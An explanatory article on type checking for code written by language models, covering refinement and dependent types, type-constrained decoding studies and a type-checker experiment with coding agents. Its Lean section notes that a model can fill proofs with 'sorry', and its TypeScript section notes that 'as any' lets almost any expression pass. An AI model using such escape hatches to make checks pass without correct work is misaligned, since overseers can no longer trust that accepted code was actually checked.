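# Refinement and dependent types as checks on code written by language models

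## What a type checker can promise about a program

A type checker is a program that reads source code, without running it, and accepts or rejects it by fixed rules about types. A type describes a set of values, such as the integers or the lists of strings, and so determines which operations make sense on them. If a function expects an integer and another part of the program passes it a string, the checker reports an error. Java, Rust, Haskell and many other languages work this way. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020), a tutorial on stronger kinds of type, calls such type systems the most widely used method for guaranteeing that software behaves correctly.

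Language models now write much of the world's new code, and a type checker applies the same rules to it as to code written by people. The checker can be used at two points. While a model is writing, constrained decoding blocks any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a rule. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files, runs tools and reacts to their output over many steps, runs the checker after writing some code, reads the errors and tries again. In both cases, the benefit depends on what the checker can establish, which varies greatly between languages.

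### Testing and static checking

Suppose a model has written a function `get` that takes a list `xs` and an integer `i` and returns element `i`, counting from zero. A tester might run `get` on a list of three names with index 1 and check that it returns the middle name. This test is easy to run and its result is definite, but it is evidence about only one list and one index. *The Specification Spectrum* (2026), an essay on code written by models, describes the usual failure, in which the developer and the model both forget an edge case, such as an empty list, so the test passes and the code stays broken. Property-based testing and fuzzing try many more inputs. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. Fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs to look for crashes. Both find cases nobody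 thought of, but neither can try every list.

Static checking analyzes a program's code without running it, so its conclusion can cover every input, but only for the property being checked. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks that property. Soundness does not limit what a checker rejects, so a sound checker may reject programs that would have run correctly, and one that rejected every program would still be sound.

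### One function under three types

In a language with simple types, `get` has a type like this, where `a` stands for whatever type the elements have:

```
get : List a → Int → a
```

The checker now rejects `get(xs, "two")`. It accepts `get(xs, 7)` on a list of three names, and `get(xs, −1)` on any list, because 7 and −1 are integers. Depending on the language, the program may then stop with an error or return a special "undefined" value. In a language such as C, the equivalent mistake with an array can read whatever is next to it in memory. Jhala and Vazou list such leaks, along with division by zero and matrices of mismatched dimensions, among the errors that can still occur in well-typed programs.

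A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition, such as the integers greater than zero. It lets the programmer write down which indices are acceptable:

```
get : (xs : List a) → {i : Int | 0 ≤ i ≤ len xs − 1} → a
```

The condition on `i` depends on the other argument, so the permitted indices change with the list. This type is already a small specification (a formal statement of what a program must do), and it mostly specifies what the caller must ensure.

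Consider a caller that checks whether a list is in order by comparing neighbours. It holds a valid index `i` and calls `get(xs, i + 1)`. The checker has to decide whether `i + 1` belongs to the type that `get` expects, and in the scheme that Jhala and Vazou set out it does so by assembling a formula from the types of the pieces. The literal 1 has the type of integers equal to 1. Addition has a type whose result equals the sum of its arguments. The expression `i + 1` therefore gets the type of integers `v` with `v = i + 1`, and the call is acceptable if every such `v` meets the condition on indices. The result is a proof obligation, a logical formula that someone or something must show to be true before the checker accepts the code. With `n` for the length of the list, it reads:

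```
for all integers n and i:
  if    0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1
  then  0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n − 1
```

The checker passes this to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic tool that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver searches for a counterexample, meaning values that make the "if" line true and the "then" line false. If there are none, the obligation holds. The lower bound holds here because a number that is at least 0 is still at least 0 after adding 1. The upper bound fails when `i` is `n − 1`, the last position, so the checker rejects the call. The smallest counterexample is `n = 1` and `i = 0`, where the caller tries to fetch a neighbour that does not exist in a list with a single element.

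It is right to do so, and the repair is the one a careful programmer would make anyway. If the call sits inside a branch that runs only when `i + 1 < len xs`, the checker adds that condition to the "if" line, no counterexample survives, and the call passes. Alternatively the programmer can narrow the caller's own index to `0 ≤ i ≤ len xs − 2`, which settles this call and leaves a stricter obligation for whoever calls the caller. (Checkers can also infer many such conditions, so people need not write all of them.)

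A dependent type is a type that mentions program values. The refinement type above does this already, as the condition refers to `xs`, so the boundary between the two ideas is not a sharp one. The more thoroughgoing style builds the length into the list and the bound into the index:

```
get : Vec a n → Fin n → a
```

`Vec a n` is the type of lists with exactly `n` elements. Xi (2007), in *Dependent ML*, shows how a programmer can declare that the empty list has length 0 and that adding an element to the front of a list of length `n` gives one of length `n + 1`, which lets the checker confirm that joining lists of lengths `m` and `n` yields length `m + n`. `Fin n` is a type with exactly `n` values, 0 to `n − 1`. In Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, a value of `Fin n` is a number paired with a proof that it is less than `n`. According to The Lean Language Reference's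 *Finite Natural Numbers*, the compiled program keeps only the number. If `get` takes a list of type `Vec a n` and an index of type `Fin n`, a call to it on an empty list cannot be written, because `Fin 0` has no values.

In Lean, `i + 1` still type-checks at the end of the list because addition within `Fin n` wraps around, so in `Fin 3`, 2 + 1 is 0. At the last position, `get` therefore returns the first element. Lean users argued over this on their public forum when Kuznetsov (2021), in *Isn't Fin a bad type for safe array lookup?*, posted a two-element array in which index 1 + 1 fetched element 0 without an error. Tomas Skrivan replied that the type prevents reads outside the array but not reads of the wrong element. Reid Barton gave a realistic case, which is the neighbour comparison again, where the loop ends by comparing the last element with the first. A function that tests for ascending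 order would then classify the list 1, 2, 3 as unsorted.

Lean also has `Fin.succ`, which adds one to both the value and the bound, giving a `Fin (n + 1)`. The function `get` does not accept that type, so the caller must convert the result back to `Fin n` by proving that `i + 1 < n`. This is the upper bound from the earlier obligation, and it fails at the same position, the last index.

Everyday Lean code mostly uses plain numbers as indices and requires a proof at the lookup that the index is in bounds. According to Lean's *Init.GetElem* documentation, `l[i]` creates the side goal `i < l.length`, which a tactic, a small program that constructs proofs, tries to prove automatically. In an example from the *Interlude* on indexing in Functional Programming in Lean, code looks up index 3 of a three-element list, and the compiler stops with "failed to prove index is valid" and displays the unproved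 inequality. For a list of unknown length, the chapter's function that returns the third entry also takes a proof that the list has more than two entries, which each caller must supply.

A programmer can avoid the proof. The form `xs[i]?` returns an optional result, which is empty if the index is out of range, and `xs[i]!` stops the program in that case, so both delay the check until the program runs. An escape hatch is a language feature that tells the checker to accept something without checking it at all. Lean's is the word `sorry`, which stands in for any missing proof. In Kuznetsov's thread, Skrivan admitted to growing tired of index proofs and using a home-made shorthand to fill every one with `sorry`, with the plan of revisiting them when debugging began. A model told to make the errors go away can also use `sorry`.

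### Why no checker can be exact

No checker that works without annotations or proofs can accept every program free of out-of-range reads and reject all the others. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct answer, whatever the input. The theorem states that only the trivial properties of what programs do when they run are decidable, meaning those that hold of every program or of none.

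No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will make an out-of-range list read. For any program P that uses no lists, we can build a program Q that runs P and then, if P finishes, reads the second element of a one-element list. Q makes an out-of-range read exactly when P finishes, so a checker that was always right about such reads could also determine whether P finishes. Doing that for every P is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it.

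The theorem leaves plenty of room for useful guarantees, because a designer can give up something other than soundness. The checker can reject some good programs. The language can limit what its types are able to express, so that the questions that reach the checker are ones it can always answer. Or the programmer can supply a proof, and the checker need only examine it. Real systems mix these, and they differ mainly in the proportions. (Many bug-finding tools do give up soundness, and let some bad programs through in exchange for fewer false alarms.)

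Xi observes that a practical language needs type checking that always finishes and does not require too many annotations, and that designers have usually achieved this by keeping types simple. But the type system of ML, the functional language on which Dependent ML builds, cannot prevent a program from taking the first element of an empty list, because empty and non-empty lists have the same type.

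Dependent ML lets programmers index types by lengths and other quantities, but only in a small separate language of indices, never by arbitrary program code. *Dependent Types in Practical Programming* (Xi and Pfenning, 1999) showed that type checking then reduces to solving constraints. In the paper's prototype, these were linear inequalities over the integers, like those in the obligation for `i + 1`. Modern refinement types have a similar restriction, but use a somewhat larger logic. Dependent ML can still express useful properties. For example, a red-black tree is a search tree that stays balanced by obeying rules about the colours of its nodes. Checking by hand that inserting an entry preserves all these rules is tedious and error-prone, but in one of Xi's examples the type checker confirms it.

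The limits show up even in an ordinary function like `filter`, which keeps the list elements that pass some test. Linear inequalities cannot express the exact length of its result, which depends on the test and the data, so Xi gives it a weaker type that guarantees only that the output is no longer than the input. Suppose a program removes negative prices from a list that the programmer knows has none. An index that was valid for the original list is still valid for the filtered one, so using it cannot cause a failure. The checker cannot prove this from the type of `filter`, so it rejects the program, and the programmer has to add a run-time test that will always succeed.

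SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny and F\* relax the restriction on the logic. They still hand obligations to a solver, but they allow quantified conditions, such as "every element of the output also occurs in the input", so a programmer can specify much more than index bounds. However, the solver then relies on heuristics and may fail to prove a true statement. Jhala and Vazou keep quantifiers out of their conditions for this reason. They want the definition of a well-typed program not to depend on which solver is installed, and they want programmers tracing an error to be able to rule out the solver's unpredictable behavior as the cause.

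Proof assistants such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq) are at the far end of the range. A person or a model writes a proof, and the machine checks each step. Their types can express nearly anything that mathematicians can state precisely, including complete specifications, but facts that a solver would prove automatically can require a written proof. *Pitfalls of Programming with Dependent Types*, a chapter of Functional Programming in Lean, gives the example of joining two lists. When the first list is empty, the result should have length `0 + k`, and the second list has length `k`. Lean does not automatically treat lists of these lengths as having the same type. It defines addition by working through the second number, so it reduces `k + 0` to `k` automatically, but it cannot start computing `0 + k` while `k` is unknown. Showing that `0 + k` equals `k` therefore needs a proof by induction.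 The chapter concludes that once a function appears in a type, its internal workings become part of its interface, so replacing it with an equivalent version can break code elsewhere.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Undecidability makes proofs hard to find but not hard to check. A formal proof is a finite object in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check each step in turn. Functional Programming in Lean notes that a computer cannot in general determine whether two expressions are equal, but it can verify a purported proof that they are.

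A proof assistant takes advantage of this by dividing the work. Tactics, solvers and language models can propose proofs by any method, and the kernel, a small part of the system, performs the final check of every proof. If a model produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it and only some time is lost. Acceptance depends only on the kernel, and Lean has several independently written ones, so a disagreement between them can expose a bug. Such checking matters a great deal for code from language models, which can read well and still be wrong.

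A guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For an SMT-based checker, this usually includes the solver, the program that generates the obligations, and the types that the designer assigned to the built-in operations. Those types are easy to overlook. The obligation for `i + 1` assumed that computer addition works like mathematical addition. Jhala and Vazou point out that adding one to the largest fixed-width integer gives a smaller number. Their basic system assumes this does not happen, although a designer can give addition a stricter type that rules out overflow. A proof assistant's kernel is small, but whoever runs the program still relies on the compiler, the hardware, and the specification being the right one.

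Finding proofs has always taken the most work, and capable models now do part of it. A June 2026 talk by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the language, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a model of the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days. (A borrow checker controls which parts of a program may use a piece of data at the same time.) The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 repaired broken proofs and filled in the routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. The estimate for the same job without AI was five to six months. Nobody ran that comparison, and a specialist in the field is not a typical user, so the ratio is only a rough guide, though it is hard to doubt that the models saved time. Proofs used to require months of scarce expert labour,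 which confined the strongest checkers to a few critical systems. As the labour required falls, it becomes reasonable to require proofs for more programs. Someone must still state what to prove, and *The Specification Spectrum* judges that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often harder to write than the application.

### What all three versions let through

Suppose the model's implementation of `get` ignores the index and always returns the first element. Under the simple type, the checker accepts it. Under the refinement type, the checker must prove that 0 is a valid index whenever `0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1`. This holds because a list with any valid index has at least one element, so the checker correctly proves that the wrong function never reads outside the list. The checker also accepts the function under the dependent type, since a value of `Fin n` can exist only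 if `n` is at least 1. A `get` that counts from the wrong end and returns element `n − 1 − i` also passes under all three types. The types constrain the index to varying degrees and specify the type of the result, but none of them determines which element is returned.

Testing does somewhat better here. A test that fetches element 1 (the middle one) from a list of three names catches the version that always returns the first name. It misses the version that counts from the wrong end, because the middle name is in the same position from either end.

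To exclude both for every list, someone has to write down what "element `i`" means. Two equations are enough: element 0 of a list that starts with `a` is `a`, and element `i + 1` of that list is element `i` of the rest. Any function that satisfies them returns the right element at every valid index. Lean's library proves both for its lookup function, in the module that defines the notation. The equations don't catch a caller who writes `i` but needs element `i + 1`, because `i` is a valid index and `get` correctly returns the element at that position.

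## Forcing a model to write well-typed TypeScript

TypeScript is JavaScript with a type system added. Its everyday types resemble the simplest version of `get`, since they can require an index to be a number but not to fall inside the list. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) presents a constrained decoder that enforces these types while a model is writing. Earlier constrained decoders for general-purpose languages enforced only syntax, such as matching brackets, but in the paper's tests about 94% of the compile errors in generated TypeScript were type errors and the rest were syntax errors.

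### Why an ordinary type checker cannot guide decoding

An ordinary type checker judges finished programs. During decoding there is only the beginning of one, like this fragment from the paper, in which a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text is an integer:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The built-in function `parseInt` expects a string, and `num` is a number. If we run the TypeScript compiler on this fragment, it reports missing brackets, as it would for almost any unfinished program. If we add the brackets first, it reports a type error in `parseInt(num)`, even though the model could still fix the call by writing `.toString()` next.

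A decoder needs to know whether any continuation leads to a well-typed program. Mündler and colleagues express this with the prefix language. If L is the set of well-typed programs, its prefix language is

```
Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }
```

The continuation `s′` may be empty, so finished programs belong to the prefix language too. A completion engine is a procedure that decides whether a text belongs to it. Given such an engine, decoding works as follows:

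```
s = the given start of the program
repeat:
    compute the model's probabilities for the next token
    repeat:
        draw a token t
        if t is the end marker, accept it if s is in L
        otherwise, accept it if s followed by t is in Lᵖ
        if rejected, set t's probability to zero and rescale the rest
    until a token is accepted
    if t is the end marker, return s
    s = s followed by t
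```

Rejecting a token does not require another run of the model, because the model has already computed the probabilities of the alternatives. The inner loop always finds a token to accept, since `s` has at least one valid continuation and a model's vocabulary includes all the common single characters. Any program the procedure returns is well typed. However, the model may never finish the program, and in practice it sometimes runs out of time or tokens.

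### Prefix automata and the search over types

The engine is an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. Each state records which piece of syntax is being written, which variables exist, their types, and the type the surrounding code requires. Mündler and colleagues call it a prefix automaton because every state it can reach has some path to a finished, well-typed program. The engine therefore only has to check that the text so far leads to at least one state. The group builds the automaton by combining small parts, such as one for number literals and one for the variable names in scope, in ways that preserve this property.

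After `parseInt(num`, the automaton is inside an argument that must be a string, but `num` has type `number`. Of the paper's five example continuations, the automaton accepts only `.toString()`. A semicolon breaks the syntax. The letters `ber` would produce `number`, which is not a variable in this program. Adding `()` would call a number as if it were a function, and `, 10)` would end the argument while it is still a number. A decoder that enforced only syntax would block the semicolon and accept the other four. CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the study, wrote `, 10)` when unconstrained and `.toString()` under the type constraints.

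To accept the dot in `.toString()`, the engine must find a series of operations that turns a number into a string. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, looking up the member `toString` leads to the type `() => string`, a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, which is the goal. The same search handles half-written names. If the variables in scope are `x`, a number, and `xy`, a string, a model that has written `x` could still end up with either type.

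The graph can be infinite. In TypeScript, even functions have a `valueOf` member, which is a function that returns the original one, so a search could go on forever building functions that return functions. To make the search stop, the engine skips types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type that the search has not yet seen. Any route the search finds is valid, but it can miss routes that pass through the skipped types. The engine is therefore sound but not complete, since it may block a prefix that has a valid continuation.

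### What the experiment found

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval (159 problems) and MBPP (384), two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. The models had to write a function from an English description (synthesis), convert a Python function into TypeScript (translation), and fix a program that had failed to compile, given the compiler's error message (repair).

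Each model attempted every HumanEval problem four times, which makes 636 attempts per model. The results for synthesis were:

| Model | Compile errors, unconstrained | Compile errors, constrained | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
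| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Averaged over the models, compile errors in synthesis fell by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have removed only 9% and 5% of compile errors. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in synthesis and 5.0% in translation, though the paper's introduction gives the range as 3.5% to 5.5%. These are relative increases, so a 3.5% increase would take a 60% pass rate to about 62%. Repair improved by 37%, mostly because the weaker models started with such low pass rates. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B went from 11.6% to 20.9%, and Qwen2.5 32B from 65.4% to 71.2%.

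Enforcing types slowed generation moderately. The paper reports that the median time per problem rose by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, although its per-model figures for HumanEval, which run from 19.9% to 40.8%, average only 34%. The slowdown is this small because the engine rarely has to reject a token. For Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time. When the group instead checked the whole vocabulary at every step, as some syntax-only decoders do, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

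The engine covers only part of TypeScript, so it also blocks some valid programs. To estimate what an engine for the whole language could achieve, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and generated a new one under constraints only where the first had failed. Their figures therefore measure a second attempt at failed programs and can't show whether constraints would have harmed the programs that had already compiled.

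The synthesis experiments also included no comparison with an unconstrained second attempt, but the repair task suggests how one might have gone. The HumanEval repair set held 292 failed programs from all six models. Given the error message and no constraints, Qwen2.5 32B produced code that compiled for all but 36 of them. With constraints, 13 still failed to compile. So for a fairly strong model, a retry with an ordinary compiler's error message already achieves most of the reduction in compile errors.

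### Well-typed and still wrong

Compile errors fell more sharply than correct programs rose, partly because there were few compile errors to fix. Without the constraints, Qwen2.5 32B failed to compile in 17 of its 636 attempts, or 2.7%. Even if the constraints had turned every failure into a correct program, its score would have risen by only 2.7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 2.2.

Most of the remaining failures are programs that compile but do the wrong thing. For Gemma 2 2B, 16% of the HumanEval attempts did not compile and 29% passed their tests, so the other 55% compiled but failed at least one test. Type constraints don't fix these programs, and they don't ensure that the programs they help compile are correct. Over the two benchmarks, Gemma 2 2B had 99 fewer compile errors with constraints, but the change in its test scores corresponds to only about 15 more correct programs.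 The stronger models did better. For Qwen2.5 32B, 15 of the 21 programs that compiled because of the constraints were correct, probably because a strong model that makes a type error has often got the algorithm right and only a detail wrong.

The paper's examples show how types can help and where their help is limited. In a translation from Python, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` with no argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. The engine blocked the closing bracket, and the model supplied a space as the separator, which was what the program needed. In another example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that loops downwards from `n − 1` and returns the first divisor of `n`. If `n` is less than 2, the loop never runs, and the function would end without returning anything. The engine required another statement, and the model added `return 1`. This is a sensible fallback, but the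 engine would have accepted any other number.

Constraints can also lead a model into a loop. CodeLlama 34B started to generate a call to `sort` on a number, which has no such member. When the engine blocked this, the model generated `toString` instead, then kept adding slices, reversals and joins until it reached the length limit. Mündler and colleagues found that such loops caused a considerable share of the remaining compile errors.

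### When the engine blocks valid programs

The official TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code, and the engine has about 11,000. It does not support user-defined classes, type declarations, enums, most library imports, the definition of generic functions, or calls to a function that the program defines further down. It also demands some annotations that TypeScript makes optional, such as the return types of functions. (It does support `as any`, an escape hatch that lets a model pass off almost any expression as having the required type.)

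Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested whether these omissions matter for short exercises by running the same engine, with the same six models, on every attempt instead of only the failed ones. They used three temperatures, which set how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and repeated each run ten times. Constrained decoding produced fewer correct programs in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them. Even the share of its programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some constrained runs hit the time or token limit.

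The two studies are compatible because they used the engine differently. It helps a little as a fallback for programs that have already failed to compile, but does more harm than good when applied to every program.

To find out why, Biagiola and colleagues took 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the real compiler accepted. The engine rejected 982 of them, or 23%. In one, the main function calls a helper, `isPalindrome`, that is defined further down. This is legal TypeScript and a common way to organise code, but the engine does not support it. When the model wrote under constraints, the engine blocked the rest of the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The resulting program is well typed but does not detect palindromes.

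The rescaling step in the decoding loop can cause this kind of error. Suppose that after `is` a model gives 99% of the probability to the tokens that spell `isPalindrome` and 1% to everything else. If the decoder blocks those tokens, rescaling raises the 1% to 100%. But the model wrote `is` only because `isPalindrome` was likely to follow, and the decoder doesn't go back and change it. *AdapTrack* (2025), which studies this distortion, gives an example in which a function called `matrix_power` has a 0.20% chance of appearing in ordinary decoding and 57.70% in constrained decoding.

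One remedy is to train the model to avoid code that the engine cannot handle. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed the engine's check. Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without constraints. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores almost closed, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The group attributes the fall to rewarding well-typed programs whether or not they solved the problem.

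Another remedy is a complete engine, which is feasible for a simple enough language. Biagiola and colleagues built one for the syntax of TOML, a configuration file format, and measured how often a model's output exactly matched the reference answer. With the engine, Gemma 2 2B improved from 31.3% to 48.1% and Qwen2.5 32B from 40.3% to 41.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2026, stayed at 62.5% because it already made almost no syntax errors.

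They then removed features from the engine one at a time. Blocking comments made no difference. Blocking the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't change what a TOML file means, cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, and most of its runs timed out. The strongest of the three models was also the most sensitive to this gap in the engine. *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) proposes reducing the number of ways a model might write the same thing, for example by cleaning up the training data or designing languages with less variation.

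### Accepting too much instead of too little

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a framework presented at the POPL conference in January 2026, lets users write their own constraints as rules about a program's syntax tree, its structure after parsing. A user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that remove rule-breaking programs from a set. At each step, ChopChop works out the set of all programs that the text so far could still become, applies the pruners, and checks whether any programs remain.

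In the paper's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written `1+2`, ChopChop blocks a plus sign, because the second number would then be 2, which is even. It allows another 2, because the model could continue to `1+221`. There are infinitely many possible sums, but a finite recursive definition can describe them (a sum is either a number, or a sum plus a number), and the pruners work on that definition.

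ChopChop's pruner for TypeScript never removes a well-typed program in the subset of the language it covers, but it may leave some ill-typed ones. A final check on the finished program catches these, so the result is still guaranteed to be well typed. However, the model may enter a dead end that a sound pruner would have blocked.

Neither design can prevent a model from making an early choice that conflicts with code it tries to write later. In one of the paper's examples, a model declares `divisors` as a constant and tries to change it a few lines later. A type-checking decoder allows the declaration because many valid programs contain a constant with that name. It can only block the later assignment, when it is too late to alter the declaration. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts and tend to fill the remaining space with blank lines, comments or pointless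 arithmetic.

The ChopChop paper tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the 72 of 809 MBPP problems that its subset of TypeScript can express, and measured only whether the output compiled. Across five temperatures, CodeLlama 13B produced 259 compiling programs out of 360 without constraints, 319 with ChopChop, and 347 with the engine of Mündler and colleagues, which covers more of the language. Enforcing only the grammar of ChopChop's subset produced 236, fewer than with no constraints. ChopChop added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to this model's usual 81 or so, which more than doubled decoding time.

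ChopChop can also enforce a much stronger property than being well typed. In a second experiment, the models had to rewrite a formula in a small functional language without changing its meaning, and the decoder allowed only results that were provably equivalent to the original under a list of algebraic rules. CodeLlama 7B succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 without the constraint. This check excludes well-typed but wrong programs, but it requires the user to already have a correct program to compare against.

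### Why richer types are harder to enforce this way

Every engine of this kind has to deal with type inhabitation, the question of whether any expression of a given type exists. In simple type systems, the question is often easy to answer. If the code requires a string, the model can always write `""`, so the engine only has to search for ways to complete an expression already begun. Generic functions make the question much harder. Nagy and colleagues point out that no engine for type-safe decoding can be both sound and complete, citing a 1999 proof that type checking is undecidable for System F, a small formal language with generic functions.

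Refinement types add another difficulty. Suppose a model has written `get(xs,`, using the version of `get` whose index must satisfy `0 ≤ i ≤ len xs − 1`. The call can be completed only if `xs` cannot be empty at that point in the program. An SMT solver can often check such conditions, but the decoder would have to call it repeatedly as the model writes.

The problem is even harder with dependent types, because a type can state a theorem and the values of that type are its proofs. To determine whether a prefix has a valid continuation, the engine might have to determine whether the theorem is provable, which no procedure can do in general. An engine for such a language would have to block many valid programs or let the model write many prefixes that can't be completed.

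### Generating the typing proof along with the program

*TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rejecting bad tokens teaches a model nothing about types and only moves it from an ill-typed program to the next most likely well-typed one, which may be just as wrong. In this system, the model builds a proof, rather than writing program text, that some well-typed program exists, and the program comes from that proof.

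To write a function call, for instance, the model first selects the typing rule for function application. This creates two smaller goals: a function from some type A to the required type, and an argument of type A. The model then selects a rule for each, and so on until no goals remain. At each step it receives the current goal, including the types of the variables in scope, so it doesn't have to infer them from the earlier code.

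Huang and colleagues retrained two small models, with 220 million and 2 billion parameters, to write in this form. They tested them on SuFu, a research language with few existing programs to learn from, and on a subset of Java. The larger model's compile error rate fell from 61% to zero on SuFu and from 15% to 3% on Java, where some errors come from rules outside the type system. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 29.3% to 43.1% on SuFu and from 17.9% to 23.2% on Java. The SuFu test set has only 58 problems, so the model solved just eight more than before.

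The group also added the parts of the system one at a time, using the smaller model on SuFu, and the results do not fully support the argument about teaching. With the new representation but no checks, the model solved 24.1% of the problems on the first try, the same as the ordinary version that writes text. Rejecting structurally invalid steps raised this to 27.6%, and also rejecting ill-typed ones raised it to 37.9%. Supplying the current types at each step did not raise the first-try score further, although it helped somewhat when the model had ten tries. Most of the improvement came from rejecting invalid steps during generation, which constrained decoding also does. The new representation may make those rejections less disruptive, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

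### Newer models and closed interfaces

None of these studies tested a leading closed model, so it is uncertain how much type constraints would help the best models of late 2026. They would probably help very little with short TypeScript functions, because the gain cannot exceed the share of programs that fail to compile, and that share was already below 3% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval. The TOML results are consistent with this, since even a complete engine did not help the newest model.

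Enforcing types may help more in languages that are stricter or have less training data, as the SuFu results suggest. Mündler and colleagues cite a benchmark of difficult Rust problems on which code from OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile 18% of the time and code from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27%. For OCaml and Haskell, all the models tested had error rates between 40% and 60%. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Type errors might also persist in large projects, but the TypeScript engine cannot be used there because real projects depend on classes and imports, which it does not support.

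The decoding loop also needs access to the model's probabilities for the next token, including those of the alternatives to a rejected token. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial interfaces returned only the chosen tokens, so only the provider could run the loop. Providers already run constrained decoding for simpler formats, and Li, Rahili and Zhao observe in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) that it is widely used in both closed and open tools. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, offer output that follows a JSON schema, which specifies the fields a piece of data must contain.

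To do the same for TypeScript, the provider would have to maintain an engine that keeps up with changes to the language and can load each customer's types and libraries. An ordinary compiler already handles the whole language, and anyone can run it on finished code from any model.

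## Coding agents that work with an ordinary type checker

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured how much several models improve when they work as agents that can run a compiler on their own code. Compiler access raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reached 97.4%. Overall scores rose only slightly. Type-constrained decoding similarly removed many compile errors but added few correct programs.

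Those tasks involved writing new programs, but agents in real projects mostly change existing code. A type checker might help more there, because it can show that an edit in one file has broken a call in another.

### The Pyrefly experiment

Python runs programs without checking their types. Programmers can add type annotations wherever they like, and a separate tool checks them. Meta develops one such tool, Pyrefly, and in 2026 its team tested whether a type checker helps agents complete programming tasks. Pyrefly's *Talk*, given at a typing event at PyCon US, describes agents that attempted the same tasks with and without a checker. Tests determined whether each attempt succeeded, and the team recorded how many steps and how much time it took.

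The team used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python libraries, many of which are old and sparsely annotated. MetaSWEBench is an internal Meta benchmark with much better annotated code. The exact success rates come from an attendee's notes, bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026).

| | MetaSWEBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
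| Code | Meta's internal code | Django, Matplotlib, SymPy and other libraries |
| Type coverage | High | Low |
| Checker | Pyre, Meta's older checker | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Effect on success | From 79.6% to 83.9% | No meaningful change |

On the internal benchmark, the agent also took 21% fewer steps and finished 14% faster. The rise of 4.3 points means about a fifth fewer failures. Neither the transcript nor the attendee's notes give the number of tasks or a margin of error. With 200 tasks, the gain would be about nine tasks, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that much, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 2,000 tasks.

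On SWE-bench Verified, the agents often worked on type errors unrelated to the task instead of fixing the bug. Much of the older code already fails a type check, so after an edit the agent received errors about imports, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures in neighbouring code. Claude tended to fix every error it received, which helped in clean code but hurt in code with many unrelated errors. The GPT model kept to its task, but also ignored useful errors unless the team's software forced it to address them.

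The team concludes that type checking helps only when the codebase is well typed. This is plausible, and the distraction could explain it, but the experiment does not isolate type coverage as the cause because the two benchmarks also differ in code, tasks, checkers and models. Claude Opus might have handled the noisy errors better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or Pyre might have reported fewer irrelevant ones. A cleaner test would take one well-annotated codebase, remove some of the annotations, and run the same model and checker on both versions. The team lists several of these gaps and proposes a rerun on well-typed open-source projects.

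The researchers also build type checkers, so they have an interest in a positive result. But they reported that their current product made no difference on the public benchmark, which makes them more credible.

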